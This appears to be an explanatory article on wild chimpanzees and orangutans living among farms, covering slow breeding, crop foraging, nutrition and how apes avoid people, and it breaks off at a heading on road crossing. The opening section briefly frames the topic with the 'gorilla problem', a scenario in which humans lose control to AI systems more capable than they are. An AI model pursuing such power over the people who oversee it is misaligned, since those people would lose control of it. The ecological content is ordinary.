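# Great apes in farmland and plantations, and whether humans could survive alongside advanced AI in the same way

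## Great apes and the farmed landscapes they live in

Great apes are the closest living relatives of humans. Seven species survive in the wild: chimpanzees, bonobos and two species of gorilla in Africa, and three species of orangutan on Borneo and Sumatra. All seven are listed as Endangered or Critically Endangered on the international Red List of threatened species. Most chimpanzees and a large share of orangutans live outside parks and reserves. Many of these apes live in human-modified landscapes, where farming, plantations, roads and settlement largely shape the vegetation, the animal life and the dangers apes face. One common type is the forest-farm mosaic, a patchwork of fields, villages and remnant forest where apes may feed and sleep close to people's houses.

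Some writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from harming people, have compared the apes' position to the one humans might be in if developers build AI systems that are better than people at most of the tasks that confer power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the problem of keeping control in that position the gorilla problem. Whether humans could still survive alongside such systems, as some apes survive among farms, depends partly on how the apes are faring.

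### Fruit, nests and company

Chimpanzees and orangutans eat many kinds of plant food but prefer fruit when they can get it. Emery Thompson and Sabbi (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Demography of the Great Apes* that fruit is rich and patchy. Both apes arrange their social lives around the patches. Chimpanzees live in communities of about twenty to well over a hundred animals. Members split into smaller parties and meet again as food allows, a pattern primatologists call fission-fusion.

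Orangutans live in Southeast Asian forests, which produce less fruit than African forests and produce it less predictably, according to *The slow ape* (van Noordwijk, Utami Atmoko and colleagues, 2018). Occasionally much of the forest fruits at once, and several lean years may follow. Orangutans store fat well, burn energy very slowly and mostly forage alone, apart from mothers with dependent young. Farmers therefore more often face a single orangutan in the field, whereas chimpanzees may come as a whole party.

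Both apes also need trees to sleep in. They bend and weave branches into a nest, usually a new one each night, and orangutans may build another for daytime rest. In *Apes in the Anthropocene* (2015), Hockings, McLennan and colleagues wrote that apes' need for natural forest, for both food and shelter, limits what they can tolerate. Within that limit, apes have considerable behavioural flexibility, meaning they can change their behaviour within a lifetime to suit new conditions. Hockings and colleagues argue that apes can cope with surprisingly heavy disturbance where people do not persecute them and some forest remains.

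### Few births, far apart

Apes are much less flexible in how fast they breed. Emery Thompson and Sabbi report that the average interval between births across seven chimpanzee populations is between five and six years. Orangutans breed even more slowly. Van Noordwijk and colleagues pooled records from seven field sites, each with at least ten years of observation, and found an average of 7.6 years between births when the earlier infant survived to weaning. Females first gave birth at around 15.

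Long nursing is part of the reason orangutans give birth so rarely. They suckle until the age of six or seven, compared with four or five for chimpanzees, according to *Continuous and prolonged breastfeeding in wild Bornean orangutans verified with fecal proteomics*. The mother also has to recover the energy she used in pregnancy and years of nursing before she can conceive again. Captive orangutans, with steady food and veterinary care, give birth about every five and a half years.

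Such slow breeding can sustain a population only if few animals die young. Among wild orangutans, 94% of females survived to the age of first birth, a higher rate than van Noordwijk and colleagues could find for any other mammal under natural conditions. A population holds its numbers when each breeding female has, on average, one daughter who also breeds. If half of all births are female, that takes slightly more than two births at 94% survival, and an orangutan has her second at about 23. If only half of the young females survived, it would take four births, and she would not have her fourth until about 38. A chimpanzee who starts at 14 and gives birth every five and a half years has her fourth at about 31. This rough calculation ignores the fact that a mother who loses an infant conceives again sooner. A few extra deaths a year, from which a population of deer or pigs would soon recover,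 can therefore push an ape population into decline.

Chimpanzees and orangutans also differ in which sex moves away to breed, which matters once farmland separates patches of forest. Male chimpanzees stay for life in the community they were born in, while most females leave between the ages of 10 and 15 to join another. Among orangutans, males travel far and at least some daughters settle next to their mothers.

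### How many live outside protected areas

Published estimates of the share of apes living outside protected areas vary with the region, the date and the definition of protection. *Apes and agriculture* (Meijaard, Unus and colleagues, 2023) cites work published in 2019 that found 83% of West African chimpanzees living outside national parks. Hockings and colleagues had earlier given a range across West African countries. *Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest* (Seaman, Bernard and colleagues, 2019) repeats an older estimate for the whole of Borneo, and *Apes and agriculture* gives a newer one for the Indonesian part of the island.

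| Apes and region | Share outside protected areas | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, West Africa | 83% | 2019 estimate, in Meijaard and colleagues |
| Chimpanzees, range across West African countries | about 45–81% | older estimates, in Hockings and colleagues |
| Central chimpanzees and western gorillas, Central Africa | about 80% | surveys of 2003–2018, in Meijaard and colleagues |
| Orangutans, all of Borneo | 78% | older estimate, in Seaman and colleagues |
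| Orangutans, Indonesian Borneo | about 50% | 2022 estimate, in Meijaard and colleagues |

The two Bornean figures cover different areas, so the lower one is not evidence that orangutans have moved into reserves or that governments have protected more of them. Many of the apes outside protected areas live not on farms but in large forests that companies log, or in forests that villagers use without clearing them. The share that lives mainly among crops is smaller than the share outside protected areas, and none of these estimates gives it separately.

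Meijaard and colleagues estimate that 750,000 to 1.25 million great apes share their ranges with about 97 million people, or roughly 100 people for each ape (the range is 77 to 129). About 28 million people live within the range of the western chimpanzee, but fewer than 700 live within that of the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra. Farming also differs by region. In Africa, apes mostly meet smallholders, who grow rice, maize or cassava in fields typically smaller than 0.64 hectares. On Borneo and Sumatra, large companies dominate oil palm farming, although smallholders clear forest there too.

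Those people's behavior can affect apes more than the condition of the forest does. Emery Thompson and Sabbi cite research on Borneo in which distance from the nearest hunting village predicted orangutan numbers better than logging or habitat quality did. Researchers who compared 156 African sites that had apes with 134 that had none concluded that human activity threatens apes more than habitat loss does, according to Scientific American's *Great Apes’ Biggest Threat Is Human Activity, Not Habitat Loss*.

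### Four study sites

Much of the detailed knowledge of apes living among farms comes from a few places where researchers have followed known animals for years. At Bossou, in Guinea, chimpanzees spend much of their time in small patches of forest cut off from larger forest by cleared land, and they cross roads daily. Manon villagers traditionally protected them as a totem, an animal with spiritual meaning for the community, but human pressures have since helped reduce the group to a handful.

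Bulindi, in western Uganda, has no reserve. *Bulindi Area*, a site profile from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), describes 25 square kilometres of village land with a busy main road through it, where a single community of 20 to 22 chimpanzees lived in 2020–2024. People converted more than 80% of the natural forest to farmland in less than ten years.

The Sebitoli chimpanzees, also in Uganda, live in Kibale National Park and go out to feed in the fields along its edge. They are known for raiding maize at night and for how many of them have snare injuries. They show that an ape counted as protected in the table above may still spend part of its life among farmers and traps.

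The main orangutan site is the Lower Kinabatangan in Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, where strips of riverside forest lie between oil palm estates. Researchers have recorded orangutan births there since 1998, and data from the site contributed to the 7.6-year average.

### What apes change, and which changes end in harm

In 2025 Miranda Gilbert and Ammie Kalan of the University of Victoria in Canada published a review of how wild apes respond to human disturbance. They screened nearly 2,500 studies and kept 96, which between them covered all seven species, as the environmental news site Mongabay reported. The most frequent disturbances were the clearing of land for crops and logging. Apes responded most often in one of these ways:

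- crop foraging, that is, eating cultivated plants (many authors call it crop raiding);
- nesting in different places, or changing how often they reused a nest;
- travelling along or across roads and paths that people had made.

Gilbert and Kalan found no negative outcomes from the changes in nesting and took the changes as an encouraging sign of how fast apes can adjust. Crop foraging and the use of roads and paths had negative outcomes, including stress, injury and death, largely because both bring apes into conflict with people.

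Gilbert (2023) covered 56 studies in *Navigating Anthropogenic Landscapes*, an undergraduate thesis that was an earlier, smaller version of the work. Crop foraging appeared in 26 of the studies and altered nesting in 25. The next most common behaviors were fragmented or uneven use of the range, in seven studies, and road crossing, in five. Every recorded injury or death came from a study of crop foraging or road crossing. Chimpanzees featured in 46 of the studies and orangutans in only four.

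These figures count studies, so they are a poor measure of how many apes behave in a given way. A community that scientists have watched for decades can supply several papers, and Gilbert deliberately kept papers that drew on the same data. The lack of recorded harm from changed nesting also deserves some caution, because nest surveys can show that apes now sleep on steeper slopes or in different trees, but researchers seldom follow those apes long enough to learn whether they raise fewer young.

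A bigger gap is the lack of detailed research in places where people hunt apes for food. Apes there flee from all humans, including observers, which Hockings and colleagues say makes it nearly impossible to study their responses in detail. The studies in both reviews therefore come disproportionately from places where people leave apes alone or at least do not hunt them. Apes in general probably fare worse than this literature suggests.

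The same behaviour can also have different results in different villages. Sixteen of the 26 crop-foraging studies in the thesis mentioned what local people thought; half described bad relations with the apes and half described good or neutral ones. Eight studies described relations that had been good or neutral but were getting worse. An ape runs little risk by eating an abandoned crop, but may be caught in a trap if it takes a crop that is a family's main source of cash.

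### Persistence and viability

Most of this evidence concerns persistence, which means only that apes are still present in a place. Viability also requires that the population is likely to replace its losses and last for many generations. Persistence is easily mistaken for viability, particularly in animals that live for several decades. An orangutan who is 15 when the forest around her disappears could still be building nests 30 years later, even if none of her young had survived.

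Orangutans are usually counted by their nests, which makes it difficult to tell whether a population will last. Seaman and colleagues counted nests along 44 survey lines in Sabah, through logged forest, newly isolated patches and remnants within oil palm estates. They estimated the density of orangutans by dividing the density of nests by the product of three numbers: the proportion of orangutans that build nests (0.85), the nests each builder makes per day (1.00) and the days a nest stays visible (259). About 220 standing nests per square kilometre therefore mean one orangutan per square kilometre. This is a reasonable measure of how many orangutans have slept in the forest over the past several months, but it doesn't measure births, deaths or the ages of the animals. Seaman and colleagues accordingly conclude that orangutans exist in such landscapes "at least in the short-term".

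A high count can be a bad sign. When people clear forest, the apes that lived there may crowd into what is left, raising the density there while the total population falls.

Birth records do not settle the matter either, because chimpanzee populations differ far more in their death rates than in how often females give birth. *Reproductive parameters of wild and captive great apes*, a table that accompanies Emery Thompson and Sabbi's chapter, gives an average birth interval of 5.3 years for Bossou and 7.4 years for Kinabatangan (the latter from only four intervals). Both are close to those recorded elsewhere, so mothers at these sites seem to be breeding at a normal rate. But the table's shortest interval for wild chimpanzees, 5.0 years, comes from Taï, a forest in Côte d'Ivoire where leopards and disease have killed so many animals that Emery Thompson and Sabbi consider the death rate unsustainable.

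Hockings and colleagues thought it unlikely that extensively farmed land could support viable ape populations in the long term. They based this judgement on the apes' slow breeding, need for forest and small groups. Nobody had then compared births, deaths and migration across sites with different levels of disturbance. More than ten years later, *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) still describes the effect of apes' new behaviours on long-term viability as poorly understood.

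## How apes turn crops into food

Apes start eating only some of the crops that people plant. *Wild chimpanzees show group differences in selection of agricultural crops* (McLennan and Hockings, 2014) describes how a crop enters a wild animal's diet. Farmers clear forest, which removes wild fruit and puts crops within the animals' reach. Some animals recognise part of the new plant as food and try it. If it yields more energy for the effort than other available foods, they come back for it, and they may then try other crops. A group that is losing its wild food should go through these steps faster, because it has more to gain from trying new foods.

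### From first taste to habit

Chimpanzees are wary of unfamiliar food at first, both in the wild and in captivity. After villagers had to leave Mahale, a national park in Tanzania, the chimpanzees there only gradually began to eat fruit from the trees left behind. Fruit is probably the easiest crop for them to recognise, because it looks and smells ripe in much the same way as wild fruit. They may know no wild food like maize, whose cob is hidden by a husk, or cassava, whose tuber is buried in soil.

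The chimpanzees at Bulindi, the village site in Uganda, were slow to start eating maize. McLennan and Hockings found no sign that they ate any in 2007, although it grew all around them. From 2012 the chimpanzees occasionally ate the pith, the soft inside of the stalk, from young plants, and farmers remarked that the animals had started eating their maize. They still did not eat the cobs, but some chimpanzee communities within 20 kilometres did.

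Researchers know least about how crop eating spreads within a group of apes. McLennan and Hockings expected chimpanzees to learn it from one another, as elephants and black bears do with human foods, but wrote that nobody had studied the process. Some observations from Bossou, the site in Guinea, fit the idea. A photograph shows a young chimpanzee watching closely as an adult female eats cassava tubers. Adults also share crops. *Chimpanzees Share Forbidden Fruit* (Hockings, Humle and colleagues, 2007) reports 59 sharing events, excluding mothers feeding their infants, and only one involved wild plant food. Sharing lets a chimpanzee taste a crop without entering the field, but it happened only about 1.5 times a month, compared with 22 crop raids, and nobody has shown that the chimpanzees who received a crop later went to fetch it themselves. Chimpanzees living beside the same field could also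 each discover the crop on their own.

### The crops chimpanzees choose

*From Forest to Farm* (Hockings and McLennan, 2012) compiles records of crop feeding by wild chimpanzees from 33 sources dating from 1931 to 2011. The records came from 27 sites in 10 countries (three national surveys counted as one site each) and covered 36 crop species. For 24 of these, researchers had watched chimpanzees eating the crop or had found remains in dung or at feeding places. The evidence for the other 12 came from villagers' reports or from sources that gave no method.

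Few groups ate close to 36 crops. The median site had three crops on record and only one confirmed. Bossou and Bulindi had the longest lists, partly because researchers there had set out to record crop feeding.

Fruits made up 16 of the 34 confirmed foods, counting maize cobs and okra pods as fruits. A single crop can supply several foods, such as the fruit and pith of a banana plant. The kinds of plant part that chimpanzees took from farms closely matched those in their wild diet, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so they seem to have the same preferences in the fields as in the wild. The review could only count foods, because few sources recorded how long the chimpanzees spent eating each one.

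Banana was recorded as a chimpanzee food at 16 sites, sugarcane at 13, mango and maize at 12 each, papaya at 11 and cocoa at seven. All but papaya, which people mostly grow for the household, are also important staples or cash crops, and Hockings and McLennan classed those five as likely to cause high conflict. Farmers grow cassava in all 21 countries where chimpanzees live, but it was recorded as a chimpanzee food at only five sites, and confirmed at two.

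What chimpanzees take also depends on what farmers plant. In the cocoa-growing forest region of Côte d'Ivoire, a survey found chimpanzee damage to cocoa in 35% of 125 villages with chimpanzees nearby. In neighbouring Guinea, where cocoa is less common, a survey found no cocoa raiding, but it did find chimpanzees taking oranges at 32% of 74 sites.

The review provides weaker evidence on which crops chimpanzees refuse, because few of the original researchers recorded which available crops went uneaten. Finding this out requires comparing groups with access to similar crops.

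### Does the menu widen with time?

In 2014, McLennan and Hockings compared the chimpanzees at Bossou and Bulindi. The Bossou chimpanzees had eaten crops for generations. At Bulindi, people had cleared most of the forest since about 2000, and villagers regarded persistent crop raiding as recent. Over 12 months of records, each group ate crops on about a third of all days, 134 at Bossou and 120 at Bulindi.

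The two groups ate 20 crop foods between them, and McLennan and Hockings scored how easily the chimpanzees could reach each one. A food got one point for each of five conditions it met: it grew in the area the group used most, most farmers grew it, they planted it in large fields, it also grew inside the forest, and it was available for most of the year. Cassava at Bossou scored all five points. The scores explained 68% of the variation in how often the Bossou chimpanzees ate each food, but only 30% at Bulindi. Both groups ate fruit more often than other crop foods that were equally easy to reach.

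For 13 of the 20 foods, one group ate the food and the other did not. Seven of these were fruits, each absent or hard to get for the group that did not eat it. The other six grew within reach of both groups. They included maize, rice, cassava and papaya leaves, which the Bossou chimpanzees ate. The Bulindi chimpanzees ignored all four, although they were easy to get.

McLennan and Hockings concluded that chimpanzees probably eat a wider range of crops the longer they live with farming. The Bulindi chimpanzees later began eating maize pith, which fits this conclusion. But comparing two groups cannot isolate the effect of time, because the Bossou and Bulindi chimpanzees belong to different subspecies, live on opposite sides of Africa and have different wild foods. Observers also followed the Bossou chimpanzees directly, but relied mainly on the remains of meals at Bulindi. Local tradition may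 also affect which crops chimpanzees eat, as the Bossou group still ignored avocados after generations among farms. Records of one group over several decades would be a better test.

### What a crop is worth to an ape

McLennan and Ganzhorn, in *Nutritional characteristics of wild and cultivated foods for chimpanzees*, analysed 44 wild foods and 34 crop foods from Bulindi, 13 of which the chimpanzees there did not eat. The medians below come from their measurements and are per 100 grams of dry food, which removes differences in water content.

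| Content | Ripe wild fruit (21 kinds) | Ripe cultivated fruit they ate (10 kinds) | Young wild leaves (10 kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 37 g | 64 g | 5 g |
| Insoluble fibre | 17 g | 9 g | 23 g |
| Protein | 5.3 g | 4.3 g | 22.7 g |
| Fat | 1.7 g | 0.8 g | 3.2 g |
| Usable energy | 349 kcal | 373 kcal | 326 kcal |

Cultivated fruit has far more sugar than wild fruit and about half the fibre, so it is easier to digest. It also contains less of the tannins and related compounds that interfere with digestion. But it is only about 7% richer in energy. The larger advantage is the amount of food an ape can get in one place. A jackfruit can weigh up to 35 kilograms, and a large one is a full meal for an adult chimpanzee. Crops also grow close together in places an ape can remember, so it spends little time searching.

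Gram for gram, maize provides no more energy than wild fruit and may provide less. Couturier, Bortolamiol and colleagues (2022), in *All-You-Can-Eat*, cite values of 277 to 447 kcal per 100 grams for maize, against 423 to 510 for the wild fruits that chimpanzees eat at Sebitoli, on the edge of Kibale National Park. But a cob has a dry weight of 130 to 179 grams, as much as 18 to 25 of the largest figs in their sample. A whole cob would therefore supply roughly 360 to 800 kcal, a quarter to a half of the 1,500 kcal or so that they estimate an adult male uses in a day. He can pick it without climbing, and the next cob is within arm's reach.

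The same study suggests that a field can attract apes that are not hungry, and that the energy they gain from crops is limited where the forest is rich in food. Sebitoli chimpanzees took in about 48 kcal per minute of eating wild fruit. A cob therefore provides as much energy as about 8 to 17 minutes of feeding in a good fruit tree, not counting the time needed to find and climb the tree.

Entering a field is also dangerous. At Bossou, adult males scratched themselves roughly, a likely sign of anxiety, more than four times as often when they took and ate crops as when they ate wild food, but they kept raiding. In baboons and Japanese macaques, researchers have linked crops or other food from people to heavier adults, fewer infant deaths and shorter gaps between births. Such gains could outweigh some extra deaths, and chimpanzees may benefit in the same way. The average birth interval at Bossou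 is towards the short end of the range for wild chimpanzees, though data from one community cannot show that crops are the reason. Apes also breed so slowly that a few extra deaths could cancel the gain. McLennan and Hockings warn of an evolutionary trap, in which a preference that once helped an animal, in this case for sweet and plentiful food, now leads it into harm.

### Hunger or opportunity

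Apes might take crops because the forest no longer provides enough food, or because ripe crops are good food regardless of what the forest offers. Crop foraging driven by hunger should increase when wild fruit is scarce, while foraging driven by opportunity should increase when crops ripen.

Evidence from Bossou gives some support to both explanations. *Use of Wild and Cultivated Foods by Chimpanzees at Bossou* (Hockings, Anderson and Matsuzawa, 2009), based on 18 months of observation, found more crop raiding when wild fruit was scarce. In some months crops took up to a quarter of feeding time. But the chimpanzees ate maize and rice whenever these were in season, however much wild food there was. *Habitat use and nutrition of chimpanzees in an anthropogenic landscape* (Bryson-Morrison, 2017), a doctoral thesis based on a later year at Bossou, found no difference between seasons in how much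 cultivated food the chimpanzees ate.

At Bulindi, the argument that hunger drives chimpanzees to eat crops is based on how their diet changed over several years. In *Forest fragments become farmland*, McLennan, Lorenti and colleagues (2020) studied how the chimpanzees' diet responded as people cleared the remaining patches of forest. The IUCN site profile, which draws on their work, reports that the loss of wild foods led the chimpanzees to forage for crops every day. In 2007, researchers had recorded crop feeding on only 120 days, though they probably missed some because they relied largely on leftovers.

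Hunger is a reasonable explanation for this increase, but opportunity could also have contributed. Clearing forest for farms removes wild fruit and adds crops, so both possible causes grew together at Bulindi. Both also seemed to affect what the chimpanzees ate within a single year. They ate more cultivated fruit when forest fruit ran short, but they ate mangoes when mangoes were ripe.

The two causes are easier to separate at Sebitoli, where the forest stayed in place and maize was present at its edge only some of the time. Between January 2016 and January 2019, Couturier and colleagues followed individual chimpanzees, where possible from the morning nest to the evening nest. Their main analysis used 206 follows of at least six hours, covering 20 animals. They also scored the fruit on 445 trees each month and recorded when the farmers' maize was edible for chimpanzees.

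Wild fruit was no scarcer in the maize season than at other times. It took up 82.7% of the chimpanzees' feeding time, with no significant change when maize was available, and figs made up more than half of the diet. When there was maize, the chimpanzees spent more of the day travelling (33% against 26%) and less resting (29% against 34%). Couturier and colleagues concluded that maize supplemented a wild diet that was already sufficient. *Between forest and croplands*, a study of the same community's activity at night, likewise found that the amount of wild fruit had no effect on how likely the chimpanzees were to forage for maize.

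The 82.7% covers only part of what these chimpanzees ate. Observers saw them eating maize in only seven of the 206 follows, but camera traps and farmers' accounts pointed to frequent raids. Field staff turned back near the forest edge so that the chimpanzees would not feel protected while raiding, and stopped work at dusk, although the animals also visit fields after dark. The study therefore shows that the chimpanzees kept up their daytime feeding in the forest, but the share of maize in their whole diet remains unknown.

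Sebitoli's wild fruits also held about a third more energy than those at other Ugandan sites, so chimpanzees beside a poorer forest might well depend on the same maize.

### Orangutans among fruit gardens

Detailed evidence on orangutans comes from Batang Serangan in northern Sumatra, where about 1,350 small farms mingle with 2,784 hectares of degraded forest. Farmers there grow rubber and fruit trees such as jackfruit and durian. The orangutans had been out of contact with the nearest wild population for more than 25 years. For *Raiders of the Lost Bark*, Campbell-Smith, Campbell-Smith and colleagues (2011) followed 13 of them for 3,639 hours over two years, noting every two minutes what the animal was doing.

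The orangutans spent 21% of their feeding time on cultivated food, including the bark of planted trees as well as their fruit. They ate some cultivated food on 152 days of the study, but ate nothing except cultivated fruit on only ten of those days.

Bark was a larger part of their diet than any crop. It is a fallback food, a poor food that animals eat in quantity when they cannot get what they prefer. Bark accounted for 33% of feeding time at Batang Serangan, compared with 1–3% at two sites in undisturbed Sumatran forest. Fruit of all kinds accounted for 46%, compared with 66–68% at those two sites.

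The balance shifted sharply between the two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of wild fruit available | 27 | 23 |
| Kinds of cultivated fruit available | 9 | 6 |
| Days with crop foraging | 106 | 46 |
| Feeding time spent on fruit | 56% | 35% |
| Feeding time spent on bark | 22% | 44% |

The evidence favours opportunity over hunger alone as the reason the orangutans raided gardens. There were fewer than half as many raids in the lean second year as in the first, and monthly raiding rose with the supply of ripe jackfruit and durian. The second year can't fully separate the two explanations, though, because there was also less cultivated fruit to take. Hunger better explains why the orangutans stripped more bark from the farmers' jackfruit trees in the drier months of the first year, when jackfruit and durian were not available.

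These orangutans rested for 54% of the time and fed for 24%, whereas Sumatran orangutans in undisturbed forest rest for 25% and feed for 55%. Campbell-Smith and colleagues suggest that rich cultivated fruit may satisfy an orangutan sooner, or that the animals may be saving energy because so much of their food is poor. Energy saving seems the better explanation, at least for the second year, when fruit was scarce. If the orangutans had been filling up quickly on fruit, they should then have needed to feed for longer, but their feeding time did not change. Their long rests are therefore not good evidence that they had an easy life.

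Campbell-Smith and colleagues also concluded that females raided more than males, unlike at Bossou, where male chimpanzees took the greater risks. They counted 115 feeding events on crops by females and 82 by males, but they had followed females for about 2,200 hours and males for about 1,400. That is 5.2 events per 100 hours for females and 5.8 for males. Their statistical model found an effect of sex, but these rates give little reason to think that females were more willing to raid.

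Across the four sites, crop ripening largely explains when apes enter the fields. How much they rely on crops appears to depend more on the remaining forest. If farmers at Sebitoli stopped growing maize, the chimpanzees there would probably lose only a supplement to their diet, but without crops those at Bulindi might not find enough to eat. This is an inference, because nobody has measured whether either group could live without crops. McLennan and Hockings thought chimpanzees were more likely to need crops at Bulindi than at Bossou, because people had cleared the forest at Bulindi so fast.

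### What crops cannot replace

Sweet crops can replace much of the sugar in wild fruit, but they are a poor source of protein and fat. McLennan and Ganzhorn found that dry mango is 2.8% protein, sugarcane pith 1.8% and cassava 1.3%. A chimpanzee would have to eat about 800 grams of dried mango to get as much protein as there is in 100 grams of dried young wild leaves. That much mango would supply about 3,000 kcal, twice what an adult male at Sebitoli uses in a day.

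Some crops are rich in protein or fat. Groundnuts are 22% protein and 42% fat, and young papaya leaves are 30% protein, more than any other food in the Bulindi sample. The Bulindi chimpanzees ate neither, and they also left pineapples, which had one of the highest sugar contents of all the fruits. Poor nutrition cannot explain these choices. The nutrients available on farmland are therefore a poor guide to what a particular group gets from it.

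At Bossou, where the group eats a wider range of crops, the chimpanzees kept the share of protein in their diet steady through the year while their intake of carbohydrate and fat varied. Bryson-Morrison found that they did this by combining wild and cultivated foods, including food from oil palms, which grow wild and half-tended around the village. The wild fruits in her samples averaged about 12% protein and the cultivated ones about 6%, though part of that gap exists because she included seeds wherever the chimpanzees swallowed them. The group still had forest to feed in, so her results do not show that chimpanzees could balance their diet on crops alone.

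Other crops offer apes almost nothing. Tobacco is a major cash crop around Bulindi, and Hockings and McLennan link it to the clearing of forest in Uganda. Chimpanzees do not eat tobacco, so it causes few disputes over raiding, but each new field can remove wild food without replacing it. The Sumatran orangutans get mainly bark from rubber trees. Even a crop that feeds apes well lasts only until the harvest, and the farmer decides whether to plant it again. By contrast, the figs at Sebitoli included species that the chimpanzees could eat for most of the year.

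## How apes avoid people, traffic and traps

An ape that feeds among farms must weigh the food against the chance that someone will chase, injure or kill it. Ecologists describe this trade-off as a landscape of fear. Animals learn from narrow escapes where and when they are in danger, and they choose where to feed, travel and rest accordingly. A chimpanzee might visit an orange tree beside a house at dawn in a month when food is scarce, but not at noon when the forest is full of figs. Ecologists first applied the idea to predators and their prey, but it can also apply to animals' fear of people. In studies of red deer and wild boar, human activity affected the animals' behaviour more than wild predators did.

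### Fruit, villages and roads in Guinea-Bissau

*Chimpanzees balance resources and risk in an anthropogenic landscape of fear* (Bersacola, Hill and Hockings, 2021) measures this trade-off in Cantanhez National Park, Guinea-Bissau, where about 24,000 people live. The study covers a community of at least 48 chimpanzees, whose range of about 14.5 square kilometres includes two villages and five smaller settlements. Local people do not hunt chimpanzees for food, but farmers sometimes kill them for taking crops, especially oranges.

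The researchers kept 21 motion-triggered cameras on chimpanzee paths for a year. Every two weeks they scored the ripe fruit on wild and cultivated trees, and they surveyed the plants around each camera to estimate how much food was nearby. They used a statistical model to relate the number of chimpanzee detections at each camera to food, people and the distance to villages, roads and fields. In the table, a positive effect means more chimpanzee detections. If the model is right, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect.

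| Factor | Effect on chimpanzee detections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater distance from a village | +0.087 | 0.038 to 0.136 |
| Greater distance from a road | −0.103 | −0.153 to −0.054 |
| Greater distance from farmland | +0.034 | −0.007 to 0.074 |
| More people on camera | −0.001 | −0.029 to 0.028 |
| More ripe oil palm fruit | +0.022 | 0.001 to 0.043 |
| More of ten other wild fruits | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.027 |
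| More ripe mango and baobab | −0.015 | −0.041 to 0.012 |
| More ripe orange, lime and papaya | +0.012 | −0.014 to 0.039 |

The chimpanzees clearly kept away from villages and went where oil palm fruit was ripe. They did not avoid places where more people passed the cameras, and they used many of the same paths as people and ate 27 of the same wild fruits. They seem to have treated villages as dangerous, but not every person.

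The chimpanzees also used areas near roads more than areas further away. The two roads were gravel, at most about six metres wide, and carried mainly pedestrians, bicycles and motorbikes. The roads ran through the middle of the range and partly along the edge of the main forest, so the chimpanzees had good reasons to be near them.

Bersacola and colleagues also concluded that the chimpanzees took more risks when wild fruit was scarce. Oranges, limes and papayas grew only in the villages and were ripest from October to January, when there was least wild fruit. Detections rose with the supply of these village fruits, but the interval for this effect includes zero, so the evidence for the conclusion is weak. The conclusion is still plausible, and one camera photographed a chimpanzee entering a village for oranges in October. But because village fruit was ripest when wild fruit was scarcest,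 the study cannot show whether the chimpanzees took risks because they were hungry or because there was more village fruit to eat.

### Closer together and quieter

Chimpanzees that do enter guarded crops stay closer together. At Bossou, Hockings, Anderson and Matsuzawa followed one adult at a time for a total of 1,673 hours and recorded its party's spread every five minutes (*Socioecological adaptations by chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes verus, inhabiting an anthropogenically impacted habitat*, 2012). Parties feeding in trees spread over an average of 9.7 metres in guarded crops, against 18.5 metres in wild trees. In abandoned orchards the average was 18.4 metres, not significantly different from the 16.3 metres in wild trees on the same days.

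Orchard trees stand close together whether or not anyone guards them, so the comparison suggests that the chimpanzees bunched up because of the people rather than because of how the fruit grew. The test is good but small, with only 15 pairs of measurements for the abandoned orchards.

The evidence that raiding parties are also larger is weaker. Parties averaged 5.2 chimpanzees on guarded crops and 4.7 on wild food, a difference that could be due to chance. In abandoned orchards there was no difference. Hockings and colleagues later wrote in *Apes in the Anthropocene* that Bossou parties were larger on days when the chimpanzees ate crops, but the original analysis found this only when a female was at the peak of her sexual swelling, which attracts males. Males may be more willing to raid when other males are with them, or they may be showing off to the female.

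Chimpanzees also make less noise in the fields. At Bossou they called less when eating raided food than when eating wild food, and females reduced their calling the most. They carried more of the raided food away to eat in safer places. In Kibale, according to the same 2015 review, parties in croplands contained more males than parties in the centre of the range but gave fewer pant-hoots, which are loud, long-distance calls.

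At Bulindi, by contrast, parties became smaller near villages and crops. Researchers from the University of Exeter and a local chimpanzee project found that this was mostly because fewer females went there. Chimpanzees can reasonably respond to the same danger by gathering more companions or by leaving the more vulnerable animals behind, so party size alone is a poor measure of how frightened they are. An orangutan can seldom do either, because it usually forages alone and a mother has to take her infant with her.

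### Maize after dark

Farmers guard their fields less at night, and *Wild Chimpanzees on the Edge* (Krief, Cibot and colleagues, 2014) found that the Sebitoli chimpanzees take advantage of this. The researchers filmed the edge of a 1.8-hectare maize field for 20 days in February 2013. A trench meant to stop elephants separated the field from the forest, but the chimpanzees could cross it on a fallen trunk. Farmers kept watch and slept in a hut 35 metres from the trench.

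The camera recorded 14 raids. Of the 120 clips that showed chimpanzees, 41% came between sunset and midnight, including 19 clips from after twilight ended. Most earlier reports of chimpanzees active at night came from moonlit nights, but these raids happened when there was little or no moon.

By day the chimpanzees usually stopped and sat on the trunk before entering the field. At night they crossed without hesitating, stayed longer, and showed fewer signs of anxiety such as rough scratching. Mothers with clinging infants took part, as did two chimpanzees that had each lost a foot. The field was still unsafe, because dogs chased the raiders and a guard once threw a branch at a badly maimed female.

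Because one field over 20 days is a small sample, Lacroux and colleagues set up cameras over 18 square kilometres for 15 months for *Between forest and croplands*. They recorded 143 chimpanzee visits to the edge of maize fields, 57 of them (40%) at night. Inside the forest, only 36 of 796 sightings (about 5%) were at night. The field visits all ended by 10 p.m., and none took place before dawn, so the chimpanzees were staying up late rather than getting up during the night.

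The longer study also corrected two impressions left by the first. Moonlight had no effect on how often the chimpanzees were active at night, so they do not seem to choose dark nights to hide. Raiding parties were also slightly smaller than daytime forest parties, with averages of about three and just under four in Lacroux and colleagues' study. Krief and colleagues had reported a typical party of about eight at the maize field and three in the forest. The results probably differ partly because the two studies counted parties differently. Krief and colleagues treated all the chimpanzees that came before a three-hour break as one party, while Lacroux and colleagues ended a party after 15 minutes without a clip.

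Night activity was much more common at the fields than in the forest, and the farmers' habits explain this better than heat does. Farmers chase animals from the maize by day, but usually patrol no more than once or twice a night, mainly to look for elephants. Chimpanzees were also more active at night after hot days, so some of them may have been putting off feeding until it was cooler. But heat affects the forest and the field edge alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

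Night feeding is also safer in Kibale because leopards are very rare there. In a forest where leopards still kill chimpanzees, such as Taï, feeding at night to avoid people could expose chimpanzees to leopards instead.

### Crossing roads

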